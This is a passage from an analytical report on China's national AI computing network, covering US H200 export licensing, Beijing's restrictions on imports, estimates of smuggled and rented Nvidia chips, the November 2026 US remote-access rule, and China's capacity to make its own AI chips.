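The 80% share is better evidence, but it does not fit the simplest explanation, that China uses its own chips because it cannot buy American ones. A minimum share for domestic chips makes sense only if some buyers could get foreign chips and would prefer them. By June 2026 Washington had agreed to allow sales of the H200, and Beijing was still planning to limit foreign suppliers to at most a fifth of the network.

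There are two good explanations for that. Beijing may not trust the supply of US chips after Washington's reversals on the H20 in 2025, since a data center needs new chips and software support for years. Beijing may also want to guarantee sales for Huawei and other Chinese firms so that they can improve, as it did in other industries that faced no foreign embargo. Only the first explanation depends on the controls. Both are probably true, and if so, looser US rules would reduce the demand for Chinese chips but not end it.

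Other policies also favor domestic products. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of experts' comments on the new five-year plan, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes two. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when the government compares bids, and some data centers that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by as much as half. Sun gives the example of Zhipu, an AI company that adapted its models to Chinese chips because public-sector contracts practically required it. The United States had also put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, which gave the company another reason to adapt.

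Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium, argues in the same collection that the controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the chips it already has. The five-year plan provides for pooling computing nationally, sending work to data centers with spare capacity, and having local governments build in a more orderly way. Schaefer reasons that the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can directly reduce waste.

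Export controls plausibly explain why efficiency matters more now, but the policies are older. In the hub plan of May 2021, the Cyberspace Administration and its partners already wanted to improve the scheduling of computing between regions, and they warned against blind investment and an imbalance of supply and demand. Chinese companies could then buy almost any chip they wanted. The controls strengthened an existing case for the network by making idle chips a greater loss to the country.

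In DigiChina's collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute compares the new five-year plan with the previous one, released in 2021. He says the earlier plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernization, while the new one is far more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The contrast is real, although the 2021 plan had already made self-reliance in science and technology a pillar of national development. Triolo also notes that the 2021 plan came before generative AI became the main field of technological competition, so here too the controls are only one of two large changes between the plans.

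The clearest evidence is that chip shortages slowed construction. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed the company's target. According to China Securities Journal, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of AI chips, which he said the company had long wanted to buy but could not. US rules were probably a large part of the reason, but by the second half of 2025 Beijing was also discouraging purchases of the H20. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital spending was 31.9 billion yuan, 40% of the 2025 total.

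Official forecasts provide no evidence that the controls led China to plan a bigger network. The estimate was 400 billion yuan a year in both early 2022 and January 2025, although Washington had tightened the rules twice by the later date. The forecast of 800 billion came only in July 2026, when Chinese companies did not have enough computing power for a rapidly growing number of AI users. The forecasts cover different categories, so the comparison is rough, but demand for AI explains the increase at least as well as the controls do.

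## What will Washington sell China in 2026, and why has Beijing bought so little?

Since January 2026, Washington has been willing to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip announced in 2023, and AMD's comparable MI325X, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. By May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved licenses for almost 880,000 chips. Nvidia had probably sold fewer than 100,000 of its approved chips by late October, mainly because the Chinese government held back import approvals that Chinese companies wanted.

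### Terms of the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms and took effect on 15 January. Agencies now review applications to sell a chip to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

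| | H200 | MI325X | B200 (Blackwell) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 2,615 | 4,500 | none |
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,920 | 36,000 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,500 |

The H200's TPP is about three-quarters of the limit, and its memory bandwidth is also low enough. The B200, one of the main Blackwell chips, does about 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. Its TPP and memory bandwidth are both over the limits. Nvidia could still apply to sell B200s to China, but the agencies would start from a presumption of denial. The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent under the limit, so BIS probably set the limits to include that chip.

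A chip half the size of a B200 would pass both tests, with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000. But Nvidia could not use the new policy to sell a half-size Blackwell designed for China, because the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The volume cap would also block it, since exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received of that chip since it went on sale, and US customers would have received none. For chips that need a license, BIS has therefore ended Nvidia's practice of designing a new product to fit each set of limits.

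BIS states the cap in units in the rule's introduction and in total TPP in the regulation itself, but the two limits are the same for a single chip model. To export 580,000 H200s, Nvidia must have shipped at least 1.16 million to customers in the United States. Many American buyers have moved on to newer chips, so that total probably grows slowly, and the cap works more like a fixed quota than a share of current sales.

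The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. The second promise is hard to check because it requires knowing what TSMC would otherwise have made. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production processes.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test a sample of the chips and confirm their speed, memory and links.

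The customer checks are more intrusive. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries. The buyer may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to show an American agency part of its customer list. Once the chips are in China, however, BIS would find it very hard to check whether the buyer kept its promises.

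The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, so a company like Tencent has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shenzhen than in Malaysia. One reason to be stricter abroad is that Beijing's import controls, which have proved tighter than Washington's export controls, don't apply there.

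### The 25% share

The government collects its 25% share of the revenue as an import tariff, and the BIS rule does not mention this share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States, where the tariff applies, before going on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensing terms also require this route, because the chips must be tested in the United States.

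The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country. A tariff applies to the declared import value, which can be lower than the final price, so the government may receive less than a quarter of the revenue. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* put the share at "up to 25%."

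### What BIS approved

The licensing figures became public on 19 November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that the approvals covered 21 applications made between December 2025 and May 2026. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's. That leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

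BIS cut some requests sharply. On 19 December 2025, before the rule existed, Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). These four account for 31% of the approved chips. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added only after BIS approved their licenses. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not by itself bar exports.

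Critics in Congress took the records as proof of lax screening. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Nvidia had named two suspected smuggling fronts in its applications. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, said BIS had applied "little scrutiny." Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, drew the opposite conclusion, noting that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. BIS responded that several agencies consult on its decisions.

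The one-in-four figure is compatible with haste, because Kessler could have hurried the paperwork while reviewers cut the quantities. The volume cap alone would have ruled out many of the requests. Under it, the 3.4 million chips would have required shipping almost 7 million comparable chips to US customers.

None of this explains why so few chips arrived. On 14 July, Kessler told the committee that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, a quantity he called "trivial," although BIS had already licensed about ten Chinese firms (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported the same day that BIS had also cleared a unit of ZTE, the target of the 2018 export ban.

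### Beijing's own restrictions

Beijing had started steering companies away from Nvidia a year earlier. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks. The agency wanted to know whether the chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its products had such "backdoors." In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

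Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, most of it before Washington imposed its license requirement that month. It sold only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after licenses had become available again. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

The guidance on state-funded data centers followed in the fall. According to Reuters, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign AI chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Private companies could still buy foreign chips for data centers built without state money. In May 2026, nine Chinese AI chips passed a government security review, which gave cautious buyers, especially state-owned ones, a set of officially acceptable products. Foreign companies may never have submitted chips for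 the review, so the results do not show that Nvidia's chips failed.

Beijing used customs and purchase approvals to control imports of the H200. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the chip could not enter the country, and that other officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia had still delivered none by May.

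The NDRC must approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. It therefore decides how many H200s private companies may import, and it is also helping to draft the plan, which has an 80% target for domestic suppliers.

Beijing loosened its policy somewhat in the summer. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information that Reuters described in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, Tom's Hardware reported, citing the Financial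 Times. US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of them in Hong Kong.

Reuters reported on 6 November that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. Hong Kong is a poor place to use them because it lacks the spare power. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

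### How many chips has China received?

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD requests to BIS, through May 2026 | 3,444,160 |
| BIS approvals, through May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Nvidia's part of those approvals | almost 580,000 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Possible total of Beijing's approvals, as of July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s obtained by several large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

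Nvidia's accounts provide a check on these figures. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. These sales were far higher than the year before, but made up only 2% of Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

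The sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion at the same prices. Nvidia may not count chips as sold until a customer accepts them. That would fit the Financial Times report in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Reuters's two sources may also have overstated the number of chips in Hong Kong. Their figure is slightly larger than the total number of Nvidia chips approved through May, though BIS approved more buyers after that.

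If the stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is real, Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power. Those chips can do about 590 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, while China's official total for AI computing was 2,185 EFLOPS in June. Officials have not specified what precision they use for that total, but if it is 16-bit, the chips would add more than a quarter to it.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusals would be enough to explain it, but Nvidia was also under growing pressure in Washington after its longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Low sales were fairly good evidence of what Beijing wanted until Nvidia stopped shipping, but they are weaker evidence now.

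Chinese customers still buy from Nvidia. According to Inquisitr, customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, or roughly $11 billion. Licensed Hopper chips made up less than 25% of that. The rest must be other products, such as graphics cards that need no license, and may include equipment for these customers' operations abroad.

### Why is Beijing holding back?

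China has bought little despite strong demand for the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Nvidia and AMD's license applications, which cover 3.4 million chips, also suggest strong interest, although the companies may have asked for more than customers had firmly ordered.

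The same prices suggest that Beijing is not fully confident in Chinese chips. If those chips were good enough for every task, officials could let companies choose and Nvidia would lose the sales anyway. The instruction to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference suggests that officials think domestic chips can run models but can't yet adequately replace Nvidia's for training the best ones.

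Protecting the market for Chinese chips explains more of the evidence. Officials guarantee sales for Huawei and its rivals by reserving inference, which Chinese chips do best, for domestic processors. They allow the leading AI developers some H200s for the work that Chinese chips handle worst. Protection would also explain why Beijing restricts private companies, which the guidance on state-funded data centers does not cover. If protection is the main motive, Beijing should tighten the H200 allowance as Chinese factories produce more and loosen it when they fall behind.

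One set of orders does not fit the explanation that Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. They are probably more useful for inference than for training large models, so they compete with Chinese chips in the part of the market Beijing most wants to reserve for domestic suppliers. If officials let most of them in while keeping H200s out, protection cannot be the whole explanation. The case for protection becomes much stronger if they block the cards, as they reportedly did with the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025.

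Chinese officials may fear that American chips contain hidden tracking or shutdown functions, and the requirement that every shipment pass through an American lab is unlikely to reassure them. This security fear fits the restrictions on state-funded data centers better than it fits the H200 policy, because Beijing let the chips into ByteDance and Tencent, which hold data on hundreds of millions of people. Published test results, or import approvals that depended on a technical inspection, would be evidence that this fear is decisive.

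Officials may instead fear another US cutoff. That is a good reason not to build a national network around Nvidia, but a weaker reason to refuse chips already in Hong Kong, because delivered chips keep working after an embargo. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign chips and tools before earlier US restrictions for this reason. Fear of a cutoff therefore explains the limits best when combined with a desire to protect Chinese suppliers. Beijing expects to need those suppliers later, and a large stock of H200s would reduce their orders.

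Beijing might also be bargaining for Blackwell chips, or for looser controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. Trump offered the H200 after trade talks and a summit with Xi Jinping, so the chip was already part of the wider negotiations. But refusing it gives Beijing little leverage, since selling even the entire Hong Kong stock would bring Nvidia less than a sixth of one quarter's revenue. This explanation would be more likely if Beijing approved large imports soon after an American concession, and less likely if it approved them after domestic shortages instead.

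Finally, Chinese companies can get chips better than the H200 by renting Blackwell processors in foreign data centers or buying smuggled ones. This makes it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200, but doesn't give it a reason to. The price of an H200 server in China has tripled, so these other sources must also fall short of demand.

The US rule of 16 November on overseas data centers will help show how much those routes matter. If it cuts Chinese companies off from rented chips and Beijing then admits many more H200s, access abroad was probably one reason Beijing had been able to keep H200s out. Nvidia's halt, announced on 17 November, complicates this test, but Beijing could still release the chips already in Hong Kong without a new shipment from Nvidia, as long as the US licenses remain valid.

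## How much of China's AI computing still runs on American chips?

American chips probably provide more than half of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use, although few of the H200s that Washington approved have reached China. Chinese companies bought some American chips legally before the rules tightened, got others through smugglers, and rent a large number in foreign data centers. The totals are uncertain because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies rarely name their customers. On 16 November 2026, the US government announced a rule that could cut off most of the rented chips and send some of that demand back to data centers in China.

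### A rough breakdown

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling and covers the period through the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H200. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because both chips do the same number of dense 8-bit operations per second. An H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3.

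Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China had legally bought or domestically made roughly 1.2 million more, including about 220,000 in H20s. The 1.2 million is calculated from Epoch AI's comparison, in which publicly alleged smuggling cases total almost 300,000, or a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply.

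Chips rented abroad added the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, which was summarizing a South China Morning Post report.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips and older American chips bought legally (end of 2025) | about 980,000 | 34% |
| H20s bought legally before the April 2025 restrictions | 220,000 | 8% |
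| Smuggled chips (end of 2025) | 660,000 | 23% |
| Chips rented abroad (2026) | about 1,000,000 | 35% |

On these figures, American chips supply 66% of the total, and the true share for those dates is higher because the top row includes some older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling, 290,000 to 1.6 million, would put the share between 61% and 74%. The mismatch in dates is a bigger problem. Chinese factories kept producing in 2026, and if they added the equivalent of 500,000 H100s while nothing else changed, the American share would fall to 56%.

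Counting 8-bit operations also understates the H20's usefulness. The 220,000 H100-equivalents represent about 1.5 million H20s. Each H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100, so by that measure they would equal almost 1.8 million H100s. The chips China bought legally may therefore matter more for inference than the smuggled ones.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Renting became a big business because it was generally legal. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center operator could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese customers, as long as neither the operator nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

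The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data for building AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to bring the finished models home. Malaysia's government was still checking such reports that June, according to Fortune (2025).

The guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed only that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still need licenses to buy advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS's earlier enforcement pause covered only certain new duties from the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The guidance did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy Blackwell chips but could still rent them from a Malaysian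 company.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, is the best-known example of this business. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and it rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Ties this close leave little legal difference between renting chips and owning them.

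US officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 missing. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers, Grunewald reports. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

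Even if all the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, the case shows how large the rental route is. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licenses, less than a third of what Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia's revenue implies that it sold about twice as many, but some of those are probably in Hong Kong. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

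### How much have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted toward China or went missing. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other involving the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China.

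Epoch AI gives these allegations less than full weight because courts have not yet tested most of them. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and it allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, with a median assumption that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of smuggled computing power. Its resulting median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

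The other estimate starts from the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in 2024, an estimated 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, perhaps 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it might be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. The same public cases imply eight times as much smuggling if the rate is 10% as they do if it is 80%.

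News since April 2026 has both weakened and strengthened the evidence that banned chips reached China. If Nvidia did find Megaspeed's chips, up to 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases should be removed. But Grunewald reports that two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Some of these chips may already be counted in other cases. Chinese financing filings also indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

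Other researchers have reached similar totals. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because Zakaria built on a 2024 estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI based much of its gray-market calculation on the same work.

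Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Exporters in Malaysia may have good reason to hide these goods from customs officers, while Chinese importers have little. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. That amount is plausible for a single route, though some of the servers may have been ordinary ones without AI chips.

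*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the nonprofit research group C4ADS, also used trade data, along with Chinese government records and corporate filings. It identifies purchases by Chinese universities as another route, so smuggled chips do not go only to large technology companies.

### 1.5 gigawatts and "almost half"

Two higher-profile estimates appeared in late 2026. Grunewald wrote on 11 November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated and defended that figure on 4 December.

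Grunewald's figure is a share of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips in Malaysia that they use over the internet. SemiAnalysis's figure is an amount of electrical power and covers chips physically in China.

SemiAnalysis tracks shipments of AI chips through the supply chain and compares them with the data centers that companies report outside China. It has consistently found far more chips leaving the factories than those data centers hold, and concludes that many of the extra chips went to China. The firm relies partly on private sources, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 1.5-gigawatt estimate.

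The public evidence is trade data, and some of it is weaker than it looks. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. A legal office server shipped through a third country would therefore add to the gap.

Prices are better evidence. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers but reasonable for machines with eight advanced AI chips. The average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion or more for the year, and they believe even more chips reach China through the United States.

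If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would run almost 1.1 million of them. If a B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, the same power would run 750,000, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Both results are well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but SemiAnalysis's figure also covers most of another year. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding those to Epoch AI's median gives almost 1.3 million, so the two estimates are compatible if most of the 2026 trade was in smuggled AI servers.

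Grunewald's share also fits the other estimates fairly well. Smuggled and rented chips make up 58% of the total in the table above, or 49% after adding 500,000 H100-equivalents for Chinese production in 2026. "Almost half" is harder to reconcile with 1.5 gigawatts. If smuggled chips equal 1.1 to 1.7 million H100s and rented chips another million, China's legal and domestic supply would have to be about 2.3 to 2.9 million, roughly double the level at the end of 2025. That is possible, but if that supply is smaller, smuggled and rented chips make up more than half of the total.

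Neither figure is the total American share, since both leave out chips that China bought legally, including the 1.5 million H20s.

### The November 2026 rule

Congress had been trying to close the rental loophole for some time. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version. The bill would apply export controls to remote access, which would disrupt nearly two decades of cloud industry practice, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming legislation.

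The administration acted first by issuing a new rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule controls chips rather than the rental service. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to Chinese companies. Those companies' overseas subsidiaries also count as Chinese, as they do for direct sales. The rule also covers indirect access, which makes it harder to go through a reseller.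 The bureau will review license applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), summed across all chips. That allows up to 757 H200s or 333 B200s. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the limit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the chips in data centers that share resources and balance work between them, so an operator cannot get around the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. Small customers can still rent freely, and a company might be able to rent below the limit from several unrelated operators.

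An operator that already has the chips also needs a license if it later starts renting a significant volume of them to Chinese companies. Data centers that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." That threat is serious for operators that want to keep buying Nvidia chips, but weaker for those content to run their existing chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements, which could worry operators that thought they had followed the law.

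BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba. It may be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and an operator may not know which a customer is doing.

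Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Microsoft can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the license that a local competitor would need for each shipment. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

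The rule still leaves one large gap. It covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to reach chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

Companies reacted quickly. The South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, cited by Nanos and colleagues, reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators that had signed up Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects. These reports cover only about the first two weeks, and shipments could resume once BIS starts issuing licenses.

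### Will the demand move to China?

ServerNews reported a forecast, made before the rule, that rented capacity would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. Chinese companies therefore stand to lose most of their expected growth abroad as well as much of what they rent now. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, along with an end to H200 licenses, would raise US compute in 2027 from 6 times China's total to 12 times. If the US total stays about the same, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power as they otherwise would.

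At the prices in the Supermicro case, servers to replace all of the forecast 2.8 million would cost about $50 billion (340 billion yuan), or about a sixth of the plan's 2 trillion yuan budget. This estimate excludes buildings and power, and Chinese servers might cost more for the same amount of computing.

Only part of the lost demand would suit the plan's data centers, though. Companies that rent Blackwell chips to train their best models want chips at least as good, but the plan reserves most of its network for Chinese suppliers. Beijing has also been willing to allow H200s for training. Some of the rented chips probably serve users in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, and serving them from Gansu would be slow and sometimes legally awkward. Inference for users in China would be the easiest work to move to China.

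Even that work needs chips, and Chinese companies were short of them before the rule. In the short run, losing the rentals would probably raise prices and fill idle machines in Chinese data centers more than it would add capacity. This would still help the plan, because China Mobile and China Telecom could count on more paying customers, and officials would have less reason to worry about overbuilding.

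Beijing could relieve the shortage faster by releasing the H200s stored in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000 of them, they could replace about 60% of the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026. But releasing them would also reduce the pressure to buy Chinese chips. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance, and expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from fully enforcing the controls.

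The rental market could also reopen. BIS can approve licenses case by case, and in one Rhodium Group scenario, President Trump steers Chinese customers to the large American cloud companies. Chinese companies would then need the plan's data centers much less, and the operators could be left with chips that customers had wanted only because they couldn't get better ones.

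## Can China make enough AI chips for the plan?

Chinese factories probably can't supply the plan in its first years, though this depends heavily on chip prices. If chips cost about $20,000 each, the plan would need roughly 1.4 million Chinese AI chips a year. Chinese companies may ship about 2.1 million in 2026, but private buyers want many of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on supply, because Chinese chipmakers are using up their stock of foreign HBM while domestic production is only starting to grow.

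### Printing chips without the best machines

A foundry builds many identical chips, called dies, on a silicon wafer 300 millimeters across. It adds the circuits layer by layer and then cuts the dies apart. For each layer, a lithography scanner projects a pattern onto the wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines:

smallest line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process. A k of 0.28 is close to the practical limit. The best scanners China can import use 193-nanometer deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and have an aperture of 1.35, so they print lines about 40 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometer light and typically have an aperture of 0.33, which reduces the width to about 11 nanometers. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and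 the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

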